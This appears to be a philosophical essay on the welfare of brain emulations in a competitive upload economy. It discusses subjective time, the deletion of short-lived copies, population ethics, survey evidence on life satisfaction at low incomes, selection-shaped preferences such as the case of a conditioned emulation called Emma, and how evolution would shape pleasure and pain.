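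Another reader pointed out that slowing a computer's clock usually makes the machine wait longer between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If the waits resemble periods of unconsciousness, the slow Simone has longer gaps between her experiences, but the experiences themselves are no longer. Someone who measured pain by clock time could then agree that both runs contain the same amount of pain. This wouldn't apply to uploads that run faster because their circuits are faster.

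The choice of measure affects which population a fixed budget should support. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. The money that runs one lawyer at 1,000 times human speed could therefore run a million retired lawyers at a thousandth of human speed. In a calendar year, both options produce 1,000 years of subjective life. By clock time, the retired lawyers live a million years in total and the fast lawyer lives one. So anyone who thinks clock time is the right measure should want happy uploads to run slowly and unhappy ones to finish their tasks quickly. This is an odd result, because none of the uploads can feel the difference in speed.

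Doubt about subjective time also reduces the weight of fast minds less than one might expect. Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way at 10 to 30 percent, against the 70 percent that the researcher Jason Schukraft had given, though he says his own figure isn't very stable. Suppose someone gives subjective time a 20 percent chance of being the right measure for uploads and gives the rest to clock time. If both measures agree about a year at human speed, a year at 1,000 times that speed has an expected value of

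0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8

The doubt has cut the fast upload's weight by a factor of five, but she still counts for about 200 people.

### A copy that lives for two hours

Suppose the lawyer copies herself at two o'clock. The copy checks a contract while she works on another case, and at four o'clock the operator deletes the copy. Hanson sees this as more like forgetting than dying. He expects these "spurs" to do most of the work in an upload economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three.

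The deprivation account supports a harsher description. On this account, death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. The copy has an adult mind, and Hanson thinks uploads could stay competitive for perhaps a few subjective centuries. If the copy would have enjoyed those centuries, it loses far more than a human who dies at 80. Shulman and Bostrom add that dying so early may be very unfair when others live out long lives, which would give such copies a strong claim to money to extend their lives.

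How much the copy loses depends on what would have happened without the deletion. If another copy had booked the computer from five minutes later, perhaps the deleted copy lost only five minutes. But this seems too convenient for the operator. When a child dies of malaria, people think she lost decades, even if another disease would probably have killed her the next month. Similarly, the copy could have lived for centuries if somebody had paid for the computer time.

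This loss doesn't make the copy's life bad. Two pleasant hours are better for it than none, and a hundred copies that live for two hours each have as many pleasant hours as one that lives for 200. The comparison changes if death is bad in itself, as well as for what it takes away. If each hour adds w to the total value and each death subtracts d, the hundred copies produce 200w − 100d and the single copy produces 200w − d. If d is large enough, a clan that runs short-lived copies could do more harm than good, even if all their work is pleasant.

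The deletion is less bad on views where psychological connection is what matters. Kent discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine destroys a man and builds two replicas with all his memories. Parfit thought this was about as good as ordinary survival, because each replica has the right psychological links to the man, and "two does not equal zero". The lawyer can take the same attitude at two o'clock. She will have two futures, and the short one doesn't make her worse off than if she had only the other.

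The copy's position is different at one minute to four. Almost everything it remembers and cares about will continue in the original, so it loses little more than someone who takes a drug that erases an afternoon. But it shares her past only up to two o'clock, and nothing it has thought since then will affect her unless it leaves her a note. If it has just seen how to win a case, or made a friend, the insight or the friendship would otherwise end at four. It would have more to lose after a year than after two hours. If the operator had already deleted the lawyer and every other copy, nobody would carry on its memories, and its deletion would be as serious as any other death.

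The two accounts therefore disagree about when deletion is worst. According to the deprivation account, a copy usually loses more if it dies after two hours than after a century, because it had more good life ahead. If the survival of its memories and plans is what matters, the early death is less bad, because the original still has almost all of them. Selection may favour uploads who don't mind being deleted. Their attitude matters most if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but a hedonist would say that the copy loses future pleasure whether it minds or not.

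Another view, the philosopher Jeff McMahan's Embodied Mind account, implies that the original can't stand in for the copy at all. It holds that someone survives only while enough of the same brain keeps working to support consciousness. If this carries over to computers, the copy was a separate being from the moment it started, and it died at four. Restarting a saved copy on new hardware would then create somebody new. That would weaken the case for saving minds to compensate them later, because the compensation would go to someone else.

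The operator could retire copies at very low speed instead of deleting them. Running a copy at a thousandth of full speed costs about a thousandth as much. But a lawyer who makes ten copies a day would have 1,000 retired copies after 100 days, and together they would cost about as much to run as one working copy. If full speed is human speed, each retired copy would take about 42 days to live through an hour, so retirement would be a poor substitute for a career if subjective time is what counts.

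### Where one life ends and another begins

On the total view, it may not matter whether the copy's two hours belong to its own life or to the lawyer's, since the sum of welfare can be the same either way. It does matter on critical-level views, which count a life as making the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. These views subtract the threshold once for every life, so dividing the same welfare among more lives lowers the total value.

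Take a threshold of 4. The lawyer's own experiences are worth 60, and she makes fifty copies whose two hours are worth 2 each. The total view gives 160. If all the copies are episodes in her life, the critical-level view gives 160 − 4 = 156. If each copy has a life of its own, it gives

(60 − 4) + 50 × (2 − 4) = −44

Without any copies, the result would be 56. So making them is either a large improvement or a disaster, depending on how we count them, even though the counting method changes nobody's experience.

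In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley uses problems of this kind to argue for the total view. He imagines a machine that replaces some of a man's cells with those of a woman called Leah. At setting 0 it changes nothing, and at setting 1,000 the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. The time before the machine is worth 5, and the time after it is worth 4. With a threshold of 4 for each life, the outcome is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if this is all one life, and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it is two. So at some setting between 0 and 1,000, replacing a few more cells must remove four-fifths of the value.

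A defender of thresholds could reply that the end of a life matters, however small the change that causes it. Or she could apply the threshold gradually, as the resemblance to the original person fades. Thornley objects that the value of recreating Tutankhamun could then depend on whether the pharaoh liked honey, because this affects how closely the new man resembles him. An owner deciding whether to restart an old scan with a few edits would face the same problem.

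She could avoid this by holding that a life which stops, even for an instant, never resumes. But then someone who has a long and wonderful life, except that she briefly stops existing every few minutes, has had millions of short lives. The critical-level view subtracts the threshold from each of them, so with enough interruptions her existence counts as worse than that of any number of people in misery. This doesn't happen to humans, but an upload might stop for an instant whenever an operator paused her or moved her to another computer.

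Copying causes the most trouble. Thornley imagines a woman who splits in two. Each half lives for a while at a welfare of 1, then splits again, and so on. If the view subtracts 4 at each split, the two new branches add only 2, so each split makes the world worse by 2, even if each branch resembles a stretch of an excellent life. If it subtracts nothing, enough branches that are barely worth living can outweigh any population of wonderful lives, which is the kind of result thresholds were meant to prevent. Defenders can lower the threshold so that each split subtracts less, but the closer it gets to zero, the more their view resembles the total view, which has the same result.

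The total view avoids these problems only if the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its parts, which many philosophers deny. If fifty afternoons of work on one great case add up to an achievement, they may be worth more in a single life than in fifty separate ones. A supporter of the total view would then still have to decide which afternoons belong to the same life.

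## Whether a life at subsistence would be worth living

However we count the lawyer's copies, making them does them good only if their lives are worth living. Hanson thinks most would be, and he argues from history. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan reproduced on Econlib, he points out that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that about a billion people still do. Hanson has argued elsewhere that anyone who thinks poor uploads would be better off not existing should think the same of most of their own ancestors, which few people are willing to say.

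Caplan replied that a middle-class parent whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would not feel better on hearing how many others had shared this fate. He is right that a common condition can still be bad, but Hanson's argument is about consistency. It also depends on most people who lived at subsistence having had lives worth living, and on poor uploads living at least about as well as poor humans have.

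The first claim is hardest to defend for animals. A cod can lay millions of eggs in a season, but in a stable population only about two of a female's offspring survive to breed. Most cod therefore die very young, and nobody knows whether the young fish feel anything. Some people argue that wild animals' lives are plainly bad because they themselves would rather be unconscious for an hour than spend it as an average wild animal. This is also weak evidence, since a traveller with decades ahead of her may be happy to skip a dull flight but might want every hour of it if she knew she would die on landing. Humans are a better test because we can ask them how their lives are going.

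### What people on low incomes report

In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. The people lived in Indigenous and other rural communities that rely mainly on farming, fishing, herding or foraging. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 on average, although most of the sites had an estimated money income below $1,000 per person a year. The lowest site averaged 5.1, and four averaged above 8, which is comparable to the richest countries.

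National polls suggest much lower satisfaction among the poor. The Gallup World Poll asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder with steps from 0 to 10. In the 2022 figures that Galbraith and colleagues cite, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses Gallup data from 2006 to 2008 to show that people in poorer countries also tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living, and warns against romanticizing poverty. But standard of living is only part of a life, and someone dissatisfied with it can still be glad to be alive.

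Some of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the questions used. Satisfaction questions produce higher scores than the ladder, by one point on average in the latest comparison, and the difference tends to be larger where incomes are low. The ladder may make people think about money and rank. But even after subtracting a point, the average of 6.8 is still higher than the average for any country in Gallup's poorest group.

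Galbraith and colleagues found that wealth explained only about 5 percent of the variation in life satisfaction between individuals in the small-scale societies, while wealth and village together explained 35 percent. Something about the villages mattered much more than money, and earlier research suggests it could be family ties, trust, freedom and contact with nature.

Other studies of such societies are mostly encouraging, but less dramatic. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high well-being, and the most traditional Maasai group was the most satisfied. *Happy just because* found that people in three Indigenous societies rated their lives only slightly above neutral on average. Many who gave positive ratings offered no detailed reason. The study also warns that cultures differ in how they express happiness,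 so a foreign researcher's scale may not measure what it is meant to.

These surveys support the claim that people can live well on very little money. They are weaker evidence about everyone who has lived at subsistence, because interviewers can question only those who survived. Before modern medicine, a large share of children died before they grew up, and surveys of adults leave them out. A low cash income also doesn't necessarily mean living at subsistence. Only 64 percent of the households in Galbraith's study received any cash during the study period, but people who catch their own fish may have time and food to spare.

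### Where the zero line lies

None of these scales marks the zero line. A score of 5 is halfway up, but someone who answers 4 may still have a life worth living. The choice of line makes a large difference to Hanson's argument. Galbraith and colleagues fit a line to the Gallup averages that is roughly

score = 0.2 + 1.2 × log10(income per person)

The formula gives a life satisfaction score of 5 at an income of $10,000 a year. If 5 were the zero line, the average life in a typical country poorer than that would be worse than no life at all, which is hard to believe. If the zero line were 2, the corresponding income would be about $32 a year, and the average life would be worth living in every country, though some people in each would be well below the average. Our World in Data reports that satisfaction rises smoothly with income and doesn't jump at any poverty line, so the data don't identify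 an income at which life becomes worth living.

Most poor people choose to stay alive, but this doesn't settle whether a life at subsistence is worth living. Someone may carry on because dying frightens her or because others depend on her. She may also think her life is worth continuing, now that she has a husband and an upcoming holiday, and still see no reason to create another person to live the same fifty years. For a copy that nobody has made yet, the relevant question is whether its life would be worth starting.

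Some philosophers think no human life passes that test. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses David Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more people, or even no more conscious life. If Benatar is right, Hanson's first claim is false, but higher wages wouldn't make uploads' lives worth starting either. Most people who object to a subsistence economy don't want to accept his view.

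Another way to look for the zero line is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid poverty. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, put this choice to about 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined a painless disease that would kill them in, for example, 10 years. A drug could give them 10 more, but paying for it would keep them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives. Someone who doesn't discount the future should choose 20 years in poverty over 10 at their present standard of living only if a poor year is worth more than half as much to them as a year at that standard.

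By varying the numbers, Decerf and colleagues estimated the fraction of a year's value that poverty removes, which they call θ:

θ = (value of an ordinary year − value of a poor year) / value of an ordinary year

On a scale where being dead is worth zero and an ordinary year of life is worth 10, a poor year is worth 10 × (1 − θ), where θ is the share of a year's value lost to poverty. The benchmark of θ = 0.75 makes a poor year worth 2.5, so losing one year of life is about as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty. The median answer across all the countries was 0.95, which makes a poor year worth only 0.5. In Nigeria the median was 0.64, which makes it worth 3.6.

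A median of 0.95 implies a surprisingly strong fear of poverty. In the second round of the survey, some people in the United States, Colombia and Indonesia chose between 4 more years at their present standard of living and 44 years in poverty. If the median is that high, fewer than half can have chosen the 44 years. In the same round, 67 percent of respondents thought most people in their country would rather die at 50 without ever being poor than live in poverty until 75.

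These answers seem to put a poor life just above the zero line, but the method couldn't have put it below zero. Decerf and colleagues assumed that a year in poverty is never worse than a lost year, since policymakers can hardly treat a poor person's death as an improvement. If a respondent said that life at the poverty line would not be worth living, and never accepted the drug on those terms, they set her θ at 1, which makes a poor year worth exactly zero even if she thought it was worse.

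Most respondents were also not poor, and they were imagining becoming poor. When researchers showed some of them pictures of how poor households in their country live, their answers barely changed. But a picture can't show how poverty feels to someone who has had ten years to get used to it. The American poverty line in the study was $16,800 per person a year, far more than the villagers in Galbraith's study had, and most of those villagers seem fairly content. Either outsiders exaggerate how bad poverty is, or poor people have come to expect less, or both.

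The lawyer's copies would at first resemble Decerf's respondents more than Galbraith's villagers. A new copy remembers a good salary, a spouse and a house full of paintings but no longer has any of them, though after a subjective century it may not miss them.

### How an upload's poverty would differ

Hanson's second claim, that poor uploads would live about as well as poor humans, might understate their welfare. In another passage on Econlib, he writes that they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, grime or sudden death. Automation would leave them work that was at least modestly challenging. Their entertainment could be excellent, and once they were no longer competitive, they could retire in comfort for as long as they liked. They would also feel less ashamed of being poor, because nearly everyone they knew would be poor too.

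Most of this is plausible. Hunger and disease probably account for much of what was bad in the lives of poor humans, and an upload has no biological body that can starve or fall ill. The promise of retirement is harder to reconcile with subsistence wages, because a worker who earns only her running costs can't save. Someone else would have to pay for her retirement, perhaps because the prospect of it makes her work better.

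In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a defender of Hanson's view added that uploads would have bodies and surroundings that we would consider luxurious. One reader replied that more luxury soon stops bringing more benefit. Another expected competition to eliminate any upload that let its surroundings distract it from work. The defender answered that luxury need not be distracting. A sea view through an office window probably takes little computing power to simulate and might even help the lawyer concentrate, so it could survive competition, but she would lose pay if she spent an afternoon on the beach.

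That difference matters because the villagers' contentment seems to depend on things that take time or freedom. The lawyer would have time for friends only to the extent that friendship improved her work. She would also have much less freedom than a poor fisherman, who can stay at home for a day and eat less. If she stopped earning, she couldn't pay for the computer that runs her. She may also be less secure. When one family in a village has a bad year, its neighbours can sometimes help. A cheaper way of drafting contracts would make every copy of the lawyer uncompetitive at once, so none of her clan could support the others.

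Caplan doubts that uploads would be spared pain. He asks why their owners wouldn't threaten them with it to make them work harder, and carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson had argued in his book that employers almost never use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers don't use it because free workers would quit. He points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists were powerfully motivated by the fear of execution if they failed to build a bomb in time.

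Hanson's evidence therefore applies mainly to uploads that can leave. An upload whose owner can restart her, move her or refuse to switch her off has less protection than most poor people in history had. The defender on *Superintelligence 18* argues that a low wage is nothing like slavery, and that most poor people in history did not live as slaves. That is a fair point, but only about free workers.

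### Why selection weakens the evidence of willingness

Suppose an observer asks the lawyer's copies whether they are glad to exist, and they all say yes. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong doubted that this would show they had good lives. He worried that selection could fill the world with uploads that loved life but were unhappy, and that would die in huge numbers when they stopped being worth running.

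In the exchange that followed, Hanson gave his argument from history and added that frequent deaths don't have to mean frequent terror, because fear depends on how people think about dying. He also suggested that Armstrong most wanted a future full of people like himself. Armstrong denied this and said he would happily accept a world without mathematicians, academics or any copy of himself, as long as it had more freedom and fun. He objected to a world with little individual choice, a great many deaths and possibly a lot of pain. Of people in the past, he said he would rather they had lived better lives than that there had been more of them. Hanson replied that even if they disagreed about trading the number of lives against their quality, his analysis could help Armstrong find policies that might push the future in the direction Armstrong favoured. When someone asked Hanson to compare the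 upload future with life now, he said that trillions of uploads with lives worth living, in addition to billions of humans, sounded good to him.

That last answer assumes that the lives would be worth living. Armstrong's preference for better lives over more lives doesn't show that they wouldn't be, since someone can have that preference even when all the lives are far above the zero line. His point about selection is a stronger objection to Hanson's view, because it undermines the most obvious way of checking whether the lives would be worth living.

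Suppose a lender offers to copy a hundred people to work at a subsistence wage. Ninety-nine of them would want such a life only if it were worth living, and they can predict accurately whether it would be. The hundredth wants to live no matter what. All hundred will accept if the life would be worth living, but only the hundredth will if it wouldn't. Their answers are therefore excellent evidence of whether the life would be worth living.

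Now suppose copies of whoever accepted have filled the market, and a visitor asks a million of them whether they want to go on living. They all say yes whether their lives are good or bad, so she can't learn from their answers which kind of life they have, even though her survey is ten thousand times larger than the lender's. Nor can she conclude that the copies are miserable, since they may want to live because they enjoy their days.

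In 1994, Hanson expected that once uploads' values had evolved, most uploads would value life even when it was hard or short. If so, they would value it under almost any conditions the economy could sustain, and their valuing it would be little evidence of how good those conditions were.

Agreeing to be copied is even weaker evidence, because the person who agrees doesn't have to live the copy's life. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that an egoist who doesn't identify with her copies may agree without any assurance about their fate, and thinks such people are probably easy to find today. He also expects that people who would otherwise starve would let others experiment on their minds for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. Their consent would show that they preferred this to starving, which is a much lower standard than a life worth living.

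### Adaptive preferences and the case of Emma

Humans also learn to want what is available. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way "adaptive". A woman who grew up where girls never went to school may say she doesn't miss it. Her contentment is real and may make her life better, but it is poor evidence that school would have done nothing for her. We could learn more by offering her lessons and seeing whether she changes her mind.

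This test works less well for a selected upload. The woman might have wanted an education if her village had been different, and may still come to want one. Selection doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because the lawyers who insisted on free Sundays have few copies or none. A remaining lawyer who is offered a Sunday off may sincerely turn it down. She has no hidden wish for it, so unlike many people with adaptive preferences, she isn't suppressing a disappointment. But her refusal doesn't show that a free Sunday would do her no good.

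Hanson advises people who dislike the thought of such descendants to look at their world from the inside before rejecting it. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he suggests finding out what they enjoy, what makes them proud and what they would criticise about our era. This is good advice for judging unfamiliar customs, as when foragers criticised farmers. It also covers what the descendants enjoy, not only whether they want to live. But an observer who follows it will still need other ways to check some of what they tell her.

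Willingness can also come from deliberate training. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests Emma in virtual worlds that she believes are real. Whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It also makes her anxious or afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. After millions of subjective years, she holds the approved values deeply and they feel like her own. The company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on them. If asked, she will probably say she is very happy with her work filing taxes.

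Bradley and Saad deny that Emma's consent would justify how the company treats her. The training produces her consent, so she can't have consented to the training. Consent should also be informed, and the company constantly deceives her. They add that when a treatment would normally be very harmful and mainly benefits others, we should demand stronger evidence that the person really agrees, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

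The lawyer's position could be much better than Emma's, because nobody has to frighten or deceive the lawyer, and she may understand exactly how she came to exist. Her consent could therefore be informed in a way that Emma's can't be. But their answers are weak evidence of welfare for a similar reason, since the company adjusts Emma until she says yes and lenders copy whichever lawyers say yes. Bradley and Saad also note that the company has a reason to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is different from a reason to prevent her suffering.

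We shouldn't dismiss a preference just because selection or training produced it. Evolution gave humans their love for their children, and few people think that makes the love less theirs or worth less to them. It seems to matter more whether someone could learn the facts, reflect on what she wants, and change her mind. Emma's aversion to reflection keeps her from doing this. The lawyer might be able to do it, unless selection had made her unable to consider any other life.

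Even if Emma's life is good on balance, the company may still have wronged her. The company could try to make up for her training by giving her a great deal of pleasure afterwards, but Bradley and Saad reply that doing a colleague favours doesn't usually justify hurting her. Pleasure for the final version of Emma also does nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. Bradley and Saad also doubt that customers would pay for the extra pleasure. Most people buy cheap meat rather than meat from animals that had pleasant lives, and customers might choose uploads in the same way.

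### One willing, joyless worker

Suppose selection has left a copy of the lawyer who wants above all to keep drafting contracts. She is never in pain, but nothing gives her pleasure, and she is slightly bored most of the time. She has colleagues but no friends. She turns down holidays and says truthfully that she wouldn't exchange her life for any other.

Hedonism implies that her life is not worth living. If her boredom lowers her welfare by one unit a day and she has no pleasure to offset it, her total after a century is about −36,500. Her wish to continue adds nothing to this total, which falls further the longer she lives. But her daily welfare is only slightly below zero. If she also got two units a day from enjoying her coffee break, her total after a century would be about +36,500. A hedonist therefore needs to know quite precisely how she feels, and can't learn this from her willingness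 to work.

The preference-satisfaction theory implies nearly the opposite. The lawyer wants to draft contracts and does, so her life may be going very well. On this theory, her life is good for her because she wants it, so it no longer matters that selection has made her wanting it poor evidence of anything else. Hanson's case is strongest here. It is weaker on versions that count only the preferences someone would keep if she were well informed and had thought about them. The lawyer's preferences might pass this test, but nobody could tell whether Emma's would, because her trainers have made her avoid the necessary thinking. Security also matters, because if the lawyer loses her hardware to a cheaper rival, she loses what she wanted most.

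Objective-list theories give no single answer. The lawyer has some achievements and a good deal of knowledge, but no friends, no pleasure and little freedom. Her achievements might outweigh what is missing if her cases are difficult and varied, but probably not if she revises the same clause for a century. Much also depends on whether a good has to be enjoyed to count. If it does, a joyless achievement adds nothing, and she may have nothing to offset her boredom.

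The theories differ in other ways when a worker does feel pleasure. Bradley and Saad describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft invented by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its makers designed it to want to dive into the sun to collect data, and it feels intense joy as it does so. Its short life can count as very good under both hedonism and the preference theory. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that if the mission is trivial enough, the probe lacks self-respect and its makers have acted wrongly. An objective list theorist could count self-respect as part of welfare, while a hedonist could say that the probe has a good life but that its makers were wrong to create it.

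Emma's employer finds that for many office tasks she works best when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a pleasant holiday. If this belief makes her feel rested and cheerful, a hedonist counts the feeling in full, even though there was no holiday. On the preference theory, a wish for a holiday isn't satisfied just because she thinks it was, and on an objective list that includes knowledge, the false memory counts against her welfare.

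To have a good life on all three theories, the joyless lawyer would need some pleasure, some friends and more freedom, as well as the work she wants. On a subsistence wage, she could have these only if they cost nothing or made her better at drafting contracts.

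## What selection would do to pleasure and suffering

A lender can see how many contracts the joyless lawyer drafts and what she costs to run, but not how she feels. Burnham and Phelan argue in *Biological welfare economics* (2023) that natural selection shaped human emotions solely to change behaviour. Competition among copies would also shape their feelings indirectly, through the effect of those feelings on work.

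### Same choices, different lives

Suppose that, on a scale where zero is neutral, one copy feels −5 when she idles and −3 when she works. Another feels 3 when she idles and 5 when she works. Both prefer work by two units, so they behave alike and a lender has no reason to choose between them, even though the first always feels bad and the second always feels good.

This holds for more complicated choices too. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* cites a result by the writer Brian Tomasik about simple agents that learn from rewards. If such an agent lives for T periods and maximises the sum of its rewards, adding a constant c to every reward gives

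(r1 + c) + … + (rT + c) = (r1 + … + rT) + cT

The extra cT is the same whatever the agent does, so its best course of action doesn't change.

The result requires a fixed lifespan. If the first copy can switch herself off, ten more days of work are worth −30 to her and stopping is worth 0, so she stops. Lenders lose money on copies that stop, so selection would then act on the level of feeling as well as on the differences. It could keep her working by making her days pleasant, but a dread of deletion worth −1,000 would also keep her working. If her owner doesn't let her stop, she will keep working without either.

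It may also be impossible to make every feeling more pleasant without changing anything else. Reducing Suffering quotes Len Schubert's attempts to design a robot that learns only from pleasure. A robot that enjoys nursing an injured leg will try to get injured, and one that enjoys having narrowly escaped injury will look for danger. The designer could instead shift the whole scale upwards, so that injury feels only slightly good. But if the robot still yells for help, Schubert doubts that the pain has gone. Functionalists, who think a feeling is defined by its role in the mind, would agree with him.

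This objection shows that the two copies must differ somewhere inside, but they can still do the same job. People with quite different usual moods hold down similar jobs, and a teacher can get students to do well in maths by entertaining them or by threatening to fail them.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker built a formal model of evolved happiness in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). In the model, a hunter-gatherer decides where to look for fruit, and her happiness depends on how much she finds. Her happiness has upper and lower limits because her brain is finite. She also can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them is too similar.

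Given these limits, her happiness should change most steeply where that helps her tell a good choice from a slightly worse one. Rayo and Becker compare this to the eye's pupil opening in the dark. In their basic model the best arrangement is a single step, where she feels as happy as possible if she finds at least as much as her best choice would yield on average, and as unhappy as possible otherwise.

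That benchmark changes with circumstances. If yesterday's haul is the best guide to today's, she compares today's haul with yesterday's. If everyone found more because the trees were full, the benchmark rises with her neighbours' average haul. Her expected happiness is therefore the same in every period, however much she found before, and good or bad luck affects her only briefly.

A new copy who remembers earning 100,000 would at first be disappointed by 1,000, but on this model the disappointment would fade. This gives some support to Hanson's view that poor uploads could be content. It also implies that a higher wage wouldn't make them happier for long.

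The model doesn't determine how happy she would be on average. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she spends half her time at each limit, so her average is halfway between them. With limits of −2 and 10 the average is 4, and with limits of −10 and 2 it is −4. Rayo and Becker set the limits at 0 and 1 to simplify the algebra, so their 0 is the lower limit and not the zero line. They note that their results don't depend on the size of the limits. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric* has a similar example, in which an agent gets rewards between 0 and 1 and somebody has to choose which reward counts as neutral.

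Copying could also keep the benchmark from moving. An employer could save the lawyer's state in the hour after she wins a case and start every short-lived copy from there, and no copy would run long enough to get used to the victory. If frightened lawyers made fewer mistakes, the employer could just as easily start the copies from a state saved just after a bad fright.

### Whether pain would stay stronger than pleasure

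If stronger feelings produce stronger efforts, evolution probably gave animals pains that are more intense than their pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring. No meal or sex act makes as much difference per second to how many offspring an animal has, since starving takes weeks and most matings produce few young. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineered minds could have pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

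This argument is much weaker for a mind with backups. Suppose the clan backs up each lawyer every hour and one computer burns. The clan replaces the computer, perhaps with insurance money, and loses at most an hour of one copy's work, worth about 0.11 at 1,000 a year. A terror of fire would therefore add almost nothing to the clan's growth.

Uploads can also gain much faster than our ancestors could. In its *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, the Center for Reducing Suffering doubts that our ancestors could gain more by great success than they could lose by dying, because death takes a moment while having many children takes continual effort. An upload who impresses a client in one afternoon could have a thousand copies by evening, so the largest quick change in her reproductive success may be a gain.

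But backups cannot undo some losses. If one copy leaks a client's secrets, the clan may lose the trust that all 10,000 copies depend on. Selection could therefore preserve intense dread and attach it to mistakes at work. That might be worse for the lawyer than a fear of fire, because she rarely encounters fire but could make a mistake at any time.

The first uploads would inherit human pain whether or not it was useful to them. Carl Shulman argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* (2012) that designers needn't reproduce it. Injury is easy to detect and locate, so evolution connected certain nerves fairly directly to pain, while most good things are harder to identify. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may be more ways for a mind to feel bad. Shulman replied that evolved creatures link pain to damage because this was useful,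 and that an artificial mind doesn't have to. He is probably right about what designers could do. But the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that disproportionately intense suffering seems to have helped animals compete, so it might also help future minds compete.

The Center also questions whether pleasure and suffering are opposites at all. On some Epicurean views, nothing feels better than a complete absence of disturbance. If so, selection could only affect how far below that state an upload lives, and the choice between 3 and 5 in the earlier example would make no sense.

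Another asymmetry would remain even if copies had backups. Paul Christiano observes in *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020) that an animal which underrates its situation can manage, but one which overrates it may pursue rewards that don't exist or walk into real harm. Evolution has therefore limited easy pleasure, for instance through boredom. Similarly, a copy of the lawyer who discovers how to feel triumphant without winning cases will soon stop earning, while one who feels too little triumph may carry on. This is a good reason to expect selection against pleasure unrelated to work, but it doesn't imply that work itself would be unpleasant, because a copy whose mood is always high can still feel better when she does well.

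### The comparison with wild animals

Most wild animals die young, and in 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering therefore probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In his model, animals feel enjoyment if they reproduce and suffer if they fail. Selection favours a large difference between the two feelings, but producing either one uses up resources. When failure is common, increasing the difference through suffering uses more resources than doing so through enjoyment, so selection makes each failure less painful. Ng thought this reduction would be too small to offset the number of failures.

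Groff and Ng found an error in that step in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* (2019). Let CE and CS be the resources that go into enjoyment and suffering. Selection balances them where

n × E′(CE) = S′(CS)

Here E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering from a little more of each resource. If both feelings grow as some power k of the resources, with k between 0 and 1, this gives

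E/S = n^(k/(1−k))

Total suffering is nS, which is 8S when n = 8. If k is 1/4, enjoyment E is 2S, so there is four times as much suffering as enjoyment. If k is 3/4, E is 512S, so there is 64 times as much enjoyment as suffering. The two balance when k is 1/2. Nobody has measured k or knows whether the real relationship is a power function, so the model doesn't predict whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, stresses that the corrected version doesn't show that enjoyment predominates.

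The model's usual lesson, that mass early death means mass suffering, applies poorly to copied adults. A sea turtle lays hundreds of eggs and most of the hatchlings die, but a lender pays for each copy in the hope that it will earn its costs, and has no reason to fund eight lawyers so that one can work. A copy that the operator deletes on schedule has usually done its job, and it needn't starve or be eaten first. So a copy should count as a failure only if it fails at work, and there might be one failure for every eight successes.

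With n = 1/8, the results reverse. If k is 1/4, there is four times as much enjoyment as suffering. If k is 3/4, there is 64 times as much suffering as enjoyment, because selection can make failure extremely painful when it is rare. A low rate of failure therefore does not guarantee a happy population.

The assumption that feelings use a lot of energy is also doubtful for uploads. Neurons use energy when they fire, which may be why animals have strong feelings only occasionally. A program that updates every simulated neuron at every step uses about the same amount of energy whether the upload is calm, delighted or terrified.

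Some of these objections also apply to animals. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* accepts that adult mayflies, which live for a day or two, may feel little pain from injuries because they have no future in which to protect their limbs. But a young sea turtle that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its flippers. Evolution can't delay pain until the dangerous early period is over, so a hatchling probably suffers fully when a bird eats it. A copy that runs for two hours is like the hatchling. It has the lawyer's full capacity for distress, though it will never use anything it learns from distress.

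The same essay argues that cost-balancing ignores background states such as hunger and anxiety. Pain after a mistake teaches an animal not to repeat it, but hunger has to make the animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking. Such states may also be negative more often than positive, since there are more ways for something to be wrong than for everything to be right. Prey animals, for example, stay tense in places where predators hunt, even when none are nearby.

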